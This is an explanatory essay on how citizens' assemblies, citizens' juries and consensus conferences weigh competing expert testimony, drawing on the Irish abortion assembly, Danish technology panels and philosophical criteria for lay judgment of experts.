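# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative panels as judges of competing expert testimony

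## How a panel of ordinary citizens hears experts

When two experts disagree about a public question, the people who have to decide it usually cannot check either expert's claims. A minister or town councillor lacks the training to redo an engineer's calculations and has to go by other signs, such as how each expert handles questions or what each stands to gain from the answer. Since the 1970s, organisers in many countries have deliberately put ordinary citizens in this position. They bring together a group, usually by lottery so that it resembles the population, give it time to hear and question experts, and ask it what the government should do. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public, a name that goes back to the American theorist Robert Dahl. Dahl imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand citizens who would study a single issue for a year, advised by a committee of scholars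 (Breckon, Hopkins and Rickey, *Evidence vs Democracy*, 2019), but real mini-publics are smaller and quicker.

The citizens who sit on a mini-public are its members. Anyone who gives evidence to them is a witness, whether a neutral specialist, a campaigner or someone with direct experience of the problem. The panel's final vote or recommendation is its verdict. *Models of representative deliberative processes* (Česnulaitytė, 2020), a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts 289 of these exercises, all commissioned by public authorities and comprising 763 separate panels, into a dozen formats. The OECD's database has since grown to more than 600 examples (OECD, 2023).

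### The steps of a hearing

In the autumn and winter of 2013–14, three citizens' juries in Scotland considered onshore wind farms. The juries, in Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy, each had 15 to 18 members and met on two Saturdays a few weeks apart. They were a research trial and fed into no government decision, but they ran much like official ones. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with the witnesses afterwards and compares the juries with nine other mini-publics on energy and the environment.

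A hearing starts from a charge, the question the panel must answer. The commissioning authority and the organisers normally settle it together. Chwalisz, in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, asks for a neutral question in plain language. The guidance that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė gathered for the same OECD study warns against yes-or-no questions and issues that are "solely technical". If the charge follows this advice, the panel will seldom have to judge a factual dispute without also weighing a policy choice. The charge also sets the panel's authority, which is only advisory in the vast majority of the OECD's cases.

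Organisers then choose the members by lottery. In the most common method, used in 59 per cent of the OECD's cases, they send invitations to a large random sample of the population and hold a second draw among the people who volunteer. In Canada and Australia they typically post 10,000 to 20,000 letters for a panel of about 40, so only one invited person in several hundred joins the panel. Organisers stratify the second draw so that the panel matches the population on age, gender, place of residence and some measure of income or education. Some also balance the panel by attitude. Climate Assembly UK did so in 2020, based on how worried people were about climate change, while the French climate convention of 2019–20 used only demographics. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė see a case for either approach, because a panel full of like-minded volunteers lacks credibility, but every extra correction exposes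 the authority to suspicion of engineering the result. The lottery also cannot remove self-selection, since people still decide whether to answer the letter, and in 43 per cent of the cases with data they could expect neither payment nor expenses.

The organisers write the briefing, often with an advisory group of experts and stakeholders who check it for balance. About half of the panels with data on this received reading material before they first met. One handbook for organisers recommends a kit of 50 to 200 pages, on the theory that no member will read all of it but together they will cover it. The reading can be difficult. Breckon and colleagues quote a member of a French panel on the teaching of arithmetic who had to underline the evidence document, reread it and ask her husband what he thought. They also describe the broad influence of the group that oversees a mini-public, which has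 a say in the choice of members and experts, in the briefing documents and often in the topic itself.

Most of what members learn about the subject comes from the briefing and the witnesses, and Roberts and colleagues cite research in which this information influenced members' opinions more than anything else in the process. They set out five ways to choose witnesses, in order of how much control the members have:

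- The body that commissions the panel recommends them.
- The advisory group recommends them.
- The members decide how the organisers should find and select them.
- The members choose from a menu of people who have agreed to appear.
- The members name the people they want.

Researchers generally prefer the methods near the end of this list, because a sponsor who picks the witnesses can steer the result. But people who are new to a subject do not know whom they need to hear, and may ask for witnesses who share their existing views. Limited time and money also lead organisers to use methods nearer the top of the list. In Scotland the advisory group drew up the names, and the organisers approached 25 people to secure seven witnesses, all of them men. One was a member of the advisory group, chosen because nobody else could come. A much larger jury on nuclear waste and fuel in South Australia in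 2016 had more freedom. Its 350 members chose from a list of 200 candidates, 40 of whom they had added themselves.

Each Scottish jury heard one neutral witness, two who favoured wind farms and two who opposed them. Each witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, and the organisers then gave the jurors about 20 minutes to ask their own questions. Witnesses answered the remaining questions by email before the second Saturday. The organisers had asked the partisan witnesses for evidence and arguments from their own standpoint, yet at least three of the seven told Roberts and colleagues that they were there to educate the jurors, and four doubted that the jurors could learn much in the time. Other organisers restrict witnesses more. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, wants experts to give no speeches and only answer questions. In a deliberative poll on Catholic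 and Protestant schools in Northern Ireland, moderators could cut a witness off.

After the testimony, the members discuss it, usually in small groups. A facilitator with no stake in the outcome shares out the speaking time and keeps their own opinions out of the discussion. German "planning cells", a related format, have no facilitators, which saves money but leaves confident speakers free to dominate. In Scotland, no witnesses attended the second Saturday, and two of the organisers acted as information officers instead. They looked things up in the handbook or the witnesses' presentations when jurors asked, or when they thought a misunderstanding was leading the discussion astray. This gave them a small influence over what the jurors took to be true.

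Citizens' assemblies mostly decide by majority vote and may publish a minority report. Many other panels look for broad agreement, and a common rule of thumb is that about 80 per cent of members should be able to live with a recommendation. A vote count is more useful than an agreed text for learning how members judged the experts, because a text may win everyone's agreement partly by being vague.

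Members generally write the report in their own words, but some panels get help. The Irish assembly that considered abortion had its secretariat draft the report and then approved the text, and lawyers helped the French climate convention put its proposals into legal form. The report goes to the authority, which can reject it. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found follow-up data for only 55 cases. In three quarters of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations, though that share may be too high if successes are easier to trace than failures.

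### Five formats

Five formats for arranging these steps recur in the research on lay judgment. The political scientist Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971. It brought together 12 to 24 people for several days in a row. The consensus conference began in Denmark in 1987 as a way to assess new technology. British Columbia held the first citizens' assembly in 2004, on electoral reform.

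The deliberative poll, which dates from 1988, measures how individual opinions change and does not ask for a joint recommendation. Fishkin and Luskin describe it in *The Academic debate* as a survey of a random sample before and after its members read balanced briefings, talk in small groups and question competing experts.

The Citizens' Initiative Review comes from Oregon, where citizens can propose laws and the whole electorate votes on them. A small panel studies one proposal and writes a short statement for the pamphlet sent to every voter. This format is the closest to a courtroom. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 365 Oregon Laws 2011* (2011), the proposal's sponsors name two people to speak for it, a state commission names two to speak against it, and the sides get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise. Because of political pressure, organisers prepare no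 briefing, so the members depend on the campaigners and on independent experts, whom they can also question. Advocates may comment on the draft statement, but the members decide the final wording. In one statement on a criminal sentencing measure, collected by the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021), a panel of 24 voters warned of projected spending of $238 million over ten years.

| Format | Members (average) | Meeting days (average) | Who picks the witnesses | What comes out |
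|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | Usually the organisers and advisory group; sometimes members add names | Joint recommendations |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4.0 | Members take part in the choice | A joint document, in unanimous wording where possible |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Organisers and advisory group; members can often ask for more | Detailed recommendations, usually by majority vote |
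| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Organisers | Individual survey answers, before and after |
| Citizens' Initiative Review | 22 | 4.4 | The sponsors for one side, a state commission for the other | A short statement to voters |

The averages come from Česnulaitytė. The average jury size is higher than in Crosby's design because it includes Canadian and Australian panels of around 40 people. The average for assemblies is based on only six cases. Four days is probably too short for a Danish consensus conference, because the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference* describes two preparatory weekends followed by three days in public. During those weekends, the members write the questions that the experts must address, which gives them more control over the agenda than members of the other formats usually have. Experts may correct factual errors in the final document but have no say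 over its opinions.

### Three kinds of question

Experts can disagree about different kinds of questions, and the wind farms provide an example of each. Aberfeldy already had a wind farm nearby, and somebody with a sound meter can measure how loud its turbines are at the nearest house. Jurors may have no chance to do this and may only hear two witnesses give different numbers. But the question has a correct answer, and an outsider can compare the verdict with it.

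The Helensburgh wind farm was only a proposal, so claims about whether it would drive away visitors were forecasts that nobody could check at the hearing. Members can ask what happened in other towns, but then they have to judge whether those towns are similar enough. If visitor numbers fall after the turbines are built, one expert may still blame the turbines and another the weather or the exchange rate, and separating these causes takes careful research. If the town rejects the wind farm, nobody will ever observe what effect it would have had. The ten-year cost projection in Oregon was also a forecast of this kind.

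A town deciding how much change to its hills to accept for cleaner electricity is choosing between values. Measurement can't settle that choice, and an engineer has no more authority over it than a shopkeeper. People in Coldstream, which had no wind farm and no plans for one, could argue about it as well as anyone. A panel's answer can't be factually wrong, as an estimate of a noise level can, but the panel can still handle the choice badly, for instance by forgetting the people who live next to the site or by misunderstanding what it is giving up.

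Witnesses seldom separate facts, forecasts and value judgments. Someone who testifies that turbines would ruin the valley is both predicting how the landscape will change and judging its worth. The difference matters for testing lay judgment, because a researcher can mark a verdict as right or wrong only on a checkable fact, or on a forecast once its outcome is known. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė recommend mini-publics chiefly for dilemmas about values, problems with many trade-offs and long-term issues. Organisers therefore tend to convene panels on the questions where the panels' accuracy is hardest to measure.

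AI researchers have built a smaller version of the same hearing, as a possible way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and the judge questions it before deciding. They mostly use questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often the judge is right.

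## The Irish assembly on abortion and the Danish consensus conference

The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 is probably the best-known mini-public of recent decades. Its members spent five weekends on abortion, heard 25 experts and 17 campaigning or representative groups, and recommended a change to the Constitution that voters later approved by two to one. Apart from the ethics, the experts disagreed about very little of what they told the members, though people often cite the assembly as proof that ordinary citizens can handle expert evidence. The one technical dispute that bore directly on a vote was about law, and the members heard one barrister on it. Danish consensus conferences on new technology gave their panels more disputed science to judge and more control over whom they heard.

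### Five weekends on the Eighth Amendment

In 1983 Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment, which added Article 40.3.3 to the Constitution. The article recognised a right to life before birth, equal to the pregnant woman's. The result was a near-total ban on abortion. A 2013 Act allowed a doctor to end a pregnancy only when the woman's life was at real and substantial risk, including from suicide. Parliament could not relax the ban much further because only a referendum can change the Constitution.

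In July 2016 the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, set up an assembly of 99 citizens to consider the amendment and four other subjects. The government appointed Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, as chair. Unlike Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14, the assembly included no politicians. According to Participedia's *Irish Citizens' Assembly*, their exclusion was probably part of the bargain that put abortion on the agenda. A polling company recruited members door to door to fill quotas for sex, age, social class and region. Members received expenses but no pay, which Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Irish Citizens' Assembly 2016* gives as the main reason many dropped out and had to be replaced.

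An advisory group of seven academics and practitioners in political science, constitutional law, medical law and ethics, and medicine helped Laffoy plan the programme. According to *About the 2016 – 2018 Citizens' Assembly*, the body's own account of its rules, the group recommended speakers, and a steering group then ratified the names. The steering group consisted of the chair and some members elected by the others. After each weekend, Assembly members told the organisers what they wanted to hear about next, and their requests led to sessions on foetal abnormalities, rape, abortion law abroad and the experiences of women affected by the amendment.

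The Citizens' Assembly (2017) summary of the programme lists 25 experts, made up of nine doctors, eight lawyers, five ethicists, and three people from research or support services. The doctors mostly described their work. An obstetrician used invented cases to show how the 2013 Act operated, and a psychiatrist explained what happened when a pregnant woman was suicidal. The lawyers covered the history of the article, international human rights law and how parliament makes laws. One ethicist taught a general session on moral reasoning that did not cover abortion. The other four were the only experts the organisers set against opponents, with one pair debating the moral status of the foetus and the other women's autonomy.

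Laffoy, the chair, had planned it this way. At the last meeting she told the members that the assembly had started from the facts, and so had not followed the usual practice of giving each side equal time. She told the Oireachtas committee that later reviewed the recommendations that neutral experts had spared the members from wondering whether information was "driven by subjectivity or personal views". A panel that has to judge between rival experts must consider whether their testimony is biased in this way. In Ireland, Laffoy and her advisers made most of that judgment when they chose the speakers.

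The advocates came on the fourth weekend. Members first heard recordings of six women describing their own crisis pregnancies. The next day, the 17 groups each spoke for ten minutes and took questions. Going by their public positions, eight groups wanted to keep the amendment and eight wanted to remove it. The other was the Church of Ireland. Members did hear contested factual claims in these sessions. For example, a speaker for Parents for Choice argued that the amendment had not made Ireland safer for mothers, since 25 countries had lower maternal death rates. That figure is easy to check, but the amendment's effect on mothers' safety is much harder to establish, because maternal deaths depend on many things besides abortion law.

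### What the ballots asked

The members voted by secret ballot on 22 and 23 April 2017. Laffoy, her staff and the advisory group had drafted the ballot papers from the members' written suggestions. The group's three lawyers sat on the stage to answer questions about the papers. Each ballot depended on the result of the one before. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) transcript of the weekend records the votes and much of the argument over the wording.

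| Question | Votes | What the answer mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Article 40.3.3 in full? | 12 yes, 79 no | Values, with facts about how the article worked |
| Delete it, or replace or amend it? | 39 delete, 50 replace or amend | A forecast of how courts would read a deletion |
| Leave the rules to parliament, or put them in the Constitution? | 51 parliament, 38 Constitution | Values, with a forecast of what parliament would do |
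| Allow abortion when the woman's life is at real and substantial physical risk? | 82 yes, 1 never | Values |
| Allow abortion without any stated reason? | 52 yes, 29 never | Values |
| If so, up to what stage? | 25 for 12 weeks, 23 for 22 weeks, 4 for no limit | Values, with medical facts |

The fourth and fifth rows are the two extremes of a longer list. The draft ballot gave eight possible reasons for a lawful abortion. The members asked for more, and the list grew to 13, including a separate entry for social and economic circumstances. Members accepted that reason by 60 votes to 23. One member also objected that the options on the third ballot mentioned the rights of the unborn but not those of the woman, and a majority voted to add the woman's rights.

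Experts could not answer most of these questions. A doctor can tell the members how often a foetal condition leads to death, but whether the law should then permit an abortion is a moral question. The members still needed medical information. On the Sunday, one table asked how accurate the tests for abnormalities were. Adrienne Foran, a specialist in newborn care, answered that doctors could diagnose two of the fatal conditions, Edwards' and Patau syndromes, with 99 per cent accuracy. She described a second category, severe abnormalities that a child might survive, as greyer. The members had no competing estimate to weigh against hers, and there is no sign that they wanted one.

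The time limits on the ballot combined medical facts with value judgments. When a member asked where the figures of 12 and 22 weeks had come from, Elizabeth Dunn, a doctor in the advisory group, explained that most women know by 12 weeks that they are pregnant, and that until then medication is usually enough to end the pregnancy, while later abortions involve surgery and more risk. She said that after 22 weeks the foetus might be born alive. These medical facts don't show that the law should set a limit at either point. Another table had asked why there was no 18-week option, but the final ballot still offered only 12 weeks, 22 weeks or no limit. The advisers had therefore narrowed a moral choice on medical grounds before anybody voted on it.

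### The dispute over repeal

The second ballot was different because members had to judge a forecast on which lawyers disagreed. Many members wanted parliament to be free to write a new abortion law. They had to decide whether deleting Article 40.3.3 would be enough, or whether the Constitution also needed a new clause giving parliament that power.

Brian Murray was the barrister they had heard on this. His paper, *Legal Consequences of Retention, Repeal, or Amendment of Article 40.3.3* (Murray, 2017), set out how the courts might interpret each choice. In Laffoy's summary, he saw three possible consequences of simply deleting Article 40.3.3. Parliament might be free to legislate as it chose. The legal position from before 1983 might return, along with any implied right to life of the unborn. Or a pregnant woman's rights to privacy, bodily integrity and autonomy might override most other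 considerations, including any rights of the unborn. Murray thought the first outcome the most likely but could not be certain of it.

*Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (Carolan, 2017) explains why the legal effect of deleting the article was uncertain. Carolan, a constitutional lawyer, had addressed the members at their first weekend. Before 1983, several judges had said that the Constitution already protected the unborn, but the law was never clear. Lawyers could also argue about whether deleting the article would restore the earlier position, since a court might give weight to the people's deliberate decision to remove it. The law had also changed since 1983. A 2012 referendum had added rights for children, and the High Court had recently applied them to the unborn in a ruling that was under appeal.

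Just before the vote, Laffoy reminded the members of Murray's paper, which was in their packs, and told them that the effect of a simple deletion was uncertain. They voted 50 to 39 for replacement or amendment. That afternoon one member, who said they were speaking for 13 people in the room, raised a concern. The group felt that the organisers had stressed Murray's doubts right before the ballot and offered no alternative opinion. The member then read out a passage by another legal scholar, Máiréad Enright, who expected the courts to let the state protect foetal life but to balance this against the woman's health and autonomy.

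Other members were angry at the complaint. One said that they were intelligent people who had sat through months of meetings, and that it was a farce to suggest somebody had misled them. Another objected to lobbying in the room. Rachael Walsh, a lawyer in the advisory group, pointed out that Enright too had written only about what was likely. Laffoy reread her notes, found nothing misleading and refused to repeat the ballot. Nobody knows how the 13 had voted, but if six people had switched from replacement to deletion, deletion would have won.

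Murray's best guess was that deletion would work, but the majority did not simply defer to him and vote to delete. They apparently wanted to insure against his being wrong. Carolan reads the vote this way because the same members went on to support a liberal abortion law, and so had reason to want parliament's power beyond doubt. He thinks the vote showed close attention to legal detail, which is probably true of many members but not all. One member told the lawyers that he or she had voted on the basis of the legal advice and was no longer sure where the vote had led. Another asked a facilitator to read out a comment: "I am now so confused I don't know how to get there".

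The members also had to find the second expert themselves. They had been able to question Murray, but they got Enright's view as a short extract after the vote and could not question her. Carolan noticed that some members were following the debate about the assembly on Twitter, and that the issues they raised overlapped with those discussed there. If a panel hears only one side of a dispute, its members may look for the other themselves, and the organisers cannot control the quality of what they find.

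Two better-resourced bodies later considered the same question and came to opposite conclusions. Whelan's *Simple repeal of Eighth carries risks* recounts that a parliamentary committee heard lawyers in public and took private advice from a senior barrister. In December 2017 the committee recommended deleting the article. *Repeal or Replace?* (2018), on the IACL-AIDC Blog, reports that the committee considered the effect certain enough and any remaining risk worth taking. The Attorney General, who advises the government on law, agreed with the assembly. The government therefore proposed to replace the article with a short clause allowing parliament to legislate. Voters approved this on 25 May 2018 by 66.4 per cent to 33.6, according to the Council of Europe.

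The members thus reached the same position as the Attorney General, the government's own lawyer. This is some evidence that their decision was sound, but not much, since an Attorney General has good reason to prefer the safest wording. Because the new clause went in, judges never had to decide what a bare deletion would have meant, so the forecast on which the ballot depended will remain untested. The committee's reasoning also shows that the disagreement was only partly about law. Two people can agree that there is a small chance the courts would restore a right to life of the unborn and still disagree about whether to accept that risk.

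### Complaints about the speakers

Opponents of abortion made the main attacks on the assembly's fairness. In February 2017 the Pro Life Campaign complained that the members had heard nothing from people who thought the amendment had been good for Ireland, such as parents of children with Down syndrome, and asked for a whole weekend to correct this. The Irish Times' *Pro Life Campaign says choice of speakers at Citizens' Assembly not balanced* reports that the group's spokeswoman, Cora Sherlock, called a talk by Patricia Lohr the "final straw". Lohr was medical director of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, which provides abortions, including to women who travel from Ireland. Critics also objected to Gilda Sedgh of the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation in New York, who had described abortion trends around the world. A speaker for another group, Family & Life, told the members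 that somebody was steering them "towards a predetermined outcome" and that the two women's presence proved it.

In *Citizens' Assembly is being misled on abortion*, the columnist Breda O'Brien extended the charge to the way the organisers framed the issues. Critics also complained that none of the six personal testimonies came from a woman who regretted an abortion. The organisers replied that their selection reflected the submissions they had received, according to TheJournal.ie's *The Citizens' Assembly will NOT hear from a woman who regrets having an abortion* (2017). On the other side of the debate, the Abortion Rights Campaign argued in *What actually happened at the Citizens' Assembly?* that the assembly had relied too heavily on one legal expert in the vote on repeal.

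Laffoy defended her choice of speakers several times. RTÉ's *Chair of Citizens' Assembly defends selection of speakers* reports that she had looked for experts who had taken no public position on the amendment, and had asked those with links to one side to keep to a factual account. The members had wanted to know how Ireland compared with other countries and how British doctors carried out abortions. The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly chair defends presence of abortion advocates* quotes her as saying that leaving this out would have been a "serious omission". The members applauded her. One of them asked the man from Family & Life whether the two ethicists who had argued against abortion did not also have a vested interest.

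Her defence justifies the choice of subjects better than the choice of speakers. The members had asked to hear from British doctors, not specifically from the medical director of an abortion provider. A hospital consultant could have explained the procedures, and one, Peter Thompson, spoke in the same session about abortions for foetal abnormalities. Evidence from Lohr, the witness to whom critics most objected, also helped to determine the options on the ballot paper. When Dunn explained the limits of 12 and 22 weeks, she said that the clinicians had relied a good deal on one or two of the presentations, and on Lohr's in particular, for the stage at which women seek abortions. Lohr's figures may have been accurate, and nobody at the final weekend questioned them.

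The referendum provides some support for the assembly's overall result. Voters who had not attended the sessions also chose to remove the article, though 66 per cent voted to do so, compared with the 87 per cent of members who had rejected it. The gap could come from what the members learned, the kind of person who agrees to give up five weekends, or the choice of speakers, and these explanations cannot be separated using a single assembly.

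Ireland has since used the same model on a more scientific subject. Between May 2022 and January 2023, an assembly of 99 people met for five weekends, an opening day and an optional field trip to consider biodiversity loss. Its chair was a science communicator and broadcaster, not a judge. Ní Shúilleabháin (2026) recounts in *Reflections from the Chair* that a parliamentary committee backed all of the assembly's recommendations and the government backed all but ten. A panel can turn a large amount of ecology into proposals that politicians will accept, but they can accept a proposal for many reasons, so their support is a poor measure of how well the members judged the science.

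### The Danish procedure

The Danish parliament created the Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. The Board adapted its consensus conferences from American medicine, where panels of doctors and scientists heard evidence on a treatment and wrote a joint statement. The Danish panels also heard evidence and wrote a joint statement, but their members were lay people.

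The Board picked a subject that parliament was likely to face soon. It appointed a planning committee of people who knew the field and held different views on it, and commissioned an introductory text. It then assembled a panel of about 15 people, at first from volunteers who answered newspaper advertisements and later from people who replied to letters sent to a random sample. The panel was too small to represent the population statistically, so the Board aimed only for a mix of ages, occupations and backgrounds.

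At the first of the two preparatory weekends, the members learned the basics and began to list what they wanted to know. At the second, they settled the questions for the conference and reviewed the planning committee's list of possible experts. They could ask for other experts or other kinds of expertise if the list did not cover their questions. The experts received the questions in advance and prepared their answers.

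The conference itself was open to the public. On the first day, the experts gave their answers. On the second, the members cross-examined them and then withdrew to write a document, often working until late at night. On the third, they read it aloud in front of the experts, journalists and politicians, and the Board sent it to parliament. Because the members had to agree on the wording, each had some power over the text, but readers couldn't tell from it how many members had believed a particular expert.

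### Irradiated food

In 1989 the Board held a conference on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects and make food keep longer. The treatment does not make food radioactive, but scientists and consumer groups in many countries were arguing about its other effects.

Supporters could cite a 1980 conclusion by a joint committee of three international bodies, including the World Health Organization, that food irradiated up to a certain dose posed no toxicological hazard. Critics replied that radiation destroys some vitamins and creates new chemical compounds whose long-term effects were uncertain. They also feared that producers would use irradiation to rescue food that was already going bad, since it kills bacteria but leaves behind the toxins they have made. Inspectors at the time had no routine test for whether a product had been irradiated.

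Food chemists can measure the loss of vitamins, but they have no special authority in predicting whether producers would abuse the process, because that depends on how businesses and inspectors behave. Even if irradiation is safe, people in a country that already has refrigerators and a well-run food industry can reasonably ask whether they need it at all.

The panel opposed the general use of irradiation, and parliament later restricted it to dried spices. The exception makes technical sense because people eat too little spice for the lost vitamins to matter much, and the usual alternative was treatment with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. It is hard to tell how much the panel influenced the decision, because Danish consumers were already wary of irradiation and parliament might have passed the same law without a conference. The same problem applies to the first conference, held in 1987 on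 gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament later excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme, and admirers of the format often credit the panel.

It is just as hard to say whether the irradiation panel was right. International health bodies have continued to regard irradiated food as safe and later extended that judgment to higher doses. This evidence contradicts the members if they rejected irradiation because they believed it was dangerous, but no later study could prove them wrong if they rejected it because Denmark had little need for it. A single recommendation can rest on both reasons, and different members may have signed it for different ones.

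Parliament abolished the Board by law in November 2011. A non-profit foundation took over its work in June 2012, without the annual public subsidy. By then organisers in many other countries had copied the consensus conference, and the Danes had moved on to much larger exercises. In 2009 the Board coordinated World Wide Views on Global Warming, in which about 4,000 people in 38 countries discussed climate policy on the same day. The organisers had to give everyone the same questions so that they could compare answers across countries. Participants therefore lost the power to write their own questions, the most distinctive feature of the Danish format.

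### Who controlled the questions and the witnesses

Parliament set the Irish panel's subject, and the Board set the Danish panel's. Within that subject, the Irish members could ask for topics, and the organisers generally provided them, but the advisory group proposed the experts. Laffoy asked the members which campaigning groups they wanted to hear, then adjusted for balance and made the final decision on which to invite. The members had their greatest influence at the end, when they rewrote parts of the ballot.

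The Danish members settled the questions at the beginning and had a say in who would answer them. If a Danish panel had known of a dispute between lawyers like the one over repeal, it could have put the question to two of the lawyers and cross-examined both in public. The Irish members had Murray's paper, explanations from the advisory group's lawyers, and an extract that a fellow member had found.

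But a panel has to know that a dispute exists before it can ask for both sides. The Danish members relied on the introductory text and a planning committee's list of experts to learn of disputes, so the committee's own balance still mattered a great deal. In Ireland, more than four months passed between the first session on the law and the vote, but the complaint that an opposing lawyer was missing was raised on the floor only after the second ballot.

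## The case that lay panels can judge between experts

During the argument over repeal, the Irish members had two lawyers' forecasts of what the courts would do, and most members could not check either lawyer's reasoning. Philosophers have discussed this problem since Plato, whose Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who only claims to be one. John Hardwig concluded that lay people's trust in experts is necessarily blind, because they lack the experts' reasons. Alvin Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that people who cannot follow a specialist's argument may still have other good reasons to think that one specialist knows more than another.

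The case for lay panels starts from this reply. Its supporters expect members to judge the experts, and to do it better together than alone, without mastering law or hydrology in a few weekends.

### Two hydrologists and a flood barrier

Suppose a river town plans a flood barrier three metres high and asks a citizens' jury whether that is enough. Two hydrologists testify. Hale thinks the barrier will hold back the "100-year flood", which has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year. Okafor thinks such a flood would come over the top by 40 centimetres. Hale uses all 60 years of readings from the river gauge, while Okafor uses only the last 25 years of the same readings because he believes new housing upstream now sends rain into the river faster. The jurors have a day to question them.

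Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might have about rival experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of their expertise by third parties, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

**Arguments.** The jurors can find out when the housing went up, but not whether 25 recent years give a better estimate than 60 older ones. Goldman calls claims of the first kind exoteric and the second kind esoteric, and thinks esoteric claims make up much of any expert's argument. To accept Okafor's conclusion by following his argument, the jurors would have to judge whether his premises are true and how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman calls this direct justification, and novices can seldom get it.

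They may still learn something from how the experts respond to questions. Suppose jurors ask Hale twice how she allows for the new housing, and both times she replies that 60 years of data are better than 25. When they ask Okafor whether 25 years is too short, he concedes that it makes his estimate less certain and shows them by how much. Only Okafor has answered the objection to his own view, which gives him what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. The jurors can reason that the best explanation is that he knows more about this question, and so is more likely to be right. This is indirect justification, and it can mislead, since Hale may have a good answer that she failed to give. Goldman puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because coaching can improve a witness's delivery without adding to their knowledge.

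**Agreement.** Hale adds that four other consultants have endorsed her figure. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this should impress anyone. Suppose Hale would approve an adequate barrier 80 per cent of the time and an inadequate one 20 per cent of the time. Her approval is then four times as likely if the barrier is adequate, so a juror who started at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident in it. For a second expert, the juror has to compare two further probabilities:

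P(second expert agrees | Hale approves and the barrier is adequate)

P(second expert agrees | Hale approves and the barrier is inadequate)

If the second expert is as good as Hale and works independently, the chance that they agree with her is 80 per cent when she is right and 20 per cent when she is wrong. Their agreement raises the odds that she is right to sixteen to one, so the juror should be about 94 per cent confident. If the second expert always copies Hale, both probabilities are 100 per cent and the juror should stay at 80 per cent. The juror should also stay at 80 per cent if the second expert follows Hale only 40 per cent of the time, whether she is right or wrong. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this principle holds in general, though he agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea.

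Another expert's agreement is therefore useful if that expert might have caught Hale's mistake, by measuring independently or by checking her reasoning. A juror can ask how the four consultants reached their figure. If three took it from Hale's report and one surveyed the river, the jury has one useful endorsement instead of four.

Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement among experts, because it means established experts judged the holder competent. Both hydrologists have doctorates, so the jurors learn little from comparing their degrees. They would learn more by asking a third hydrologist, chosen by neither side, which of the two is better at this kind of estimate.

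**Experts' interests** are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs. In the flood dispute, Hale works for the council, which wants a cheap barrier, and Okafor receives research funding from an insurer that would gain from a taller one. Both have a motive, so the panel can't use their interests to choose between them. A bias that a whole profession shares would be harder to detect, because the experts who might correct it would have it too.

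Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be the best source of evidence for novices. A claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Once an expert has been right often enough, novices also have some reason to trust the people that expert trained.

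Floods are harder to use in this way because the important ones are rare. Suppose Hale estimated the 100-year flood for eight towns 15 years ago, and the water has since risen above her figure in three of them. If her estimates were right and the towns flooded independently, we would expect this in about one town, but it would still happen in three or more about 9 per cent of the time. Neighbouring towns can also flood in the same storm, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. The jurors would need her old reports to make even this comparison. Goldman notes that a juror in a civil trial cannot collect such records. A citizens' jury can ask its organisers for them, but they probably could not get them within a day.

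By the evening the jurors have moderate grounds for preferring Okafor, mainly because Hale failed to deal with the housing. They have also learned that she has less support than she seemed to have. They still don't know how high the river will rise. In a real dispute the sources might conflict, for example if the expert with the better answers also had more to gain. Goldman offers no formula for weighing them, and he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

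### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that public policy can rest on science that most citizens do not understand and still be democratic, as long as citizens can tell which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree. She sets out criteria that someone with a high-school education and access to the Web could apply.

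| What to judge | What a lay person can look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Position on an eight-step scale that runs from lay people, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, past fraud or plagiarism, misleading use of data, misrepresentation of opponents |
| Epistemic responsibility, or willingness to answer to other researchers | Refusal to share data or submit to peer review, repetition of refuted claims, support for crackpot theories or the people who promote them |
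| Consensus | Reviews of published research, surveys of trustworthy experts, reports from bodies such as national academies |

Anderson uses the term "dialogic irrationality" for repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. She imagines someone who denies evolution and claims that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. If the denier had instead said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, that would have counted as an answer, even though it is false. Checking for dialogic irrationality therefore lets a panel identify witnesses who ignore their critics, but not those who invent a relevant answer.

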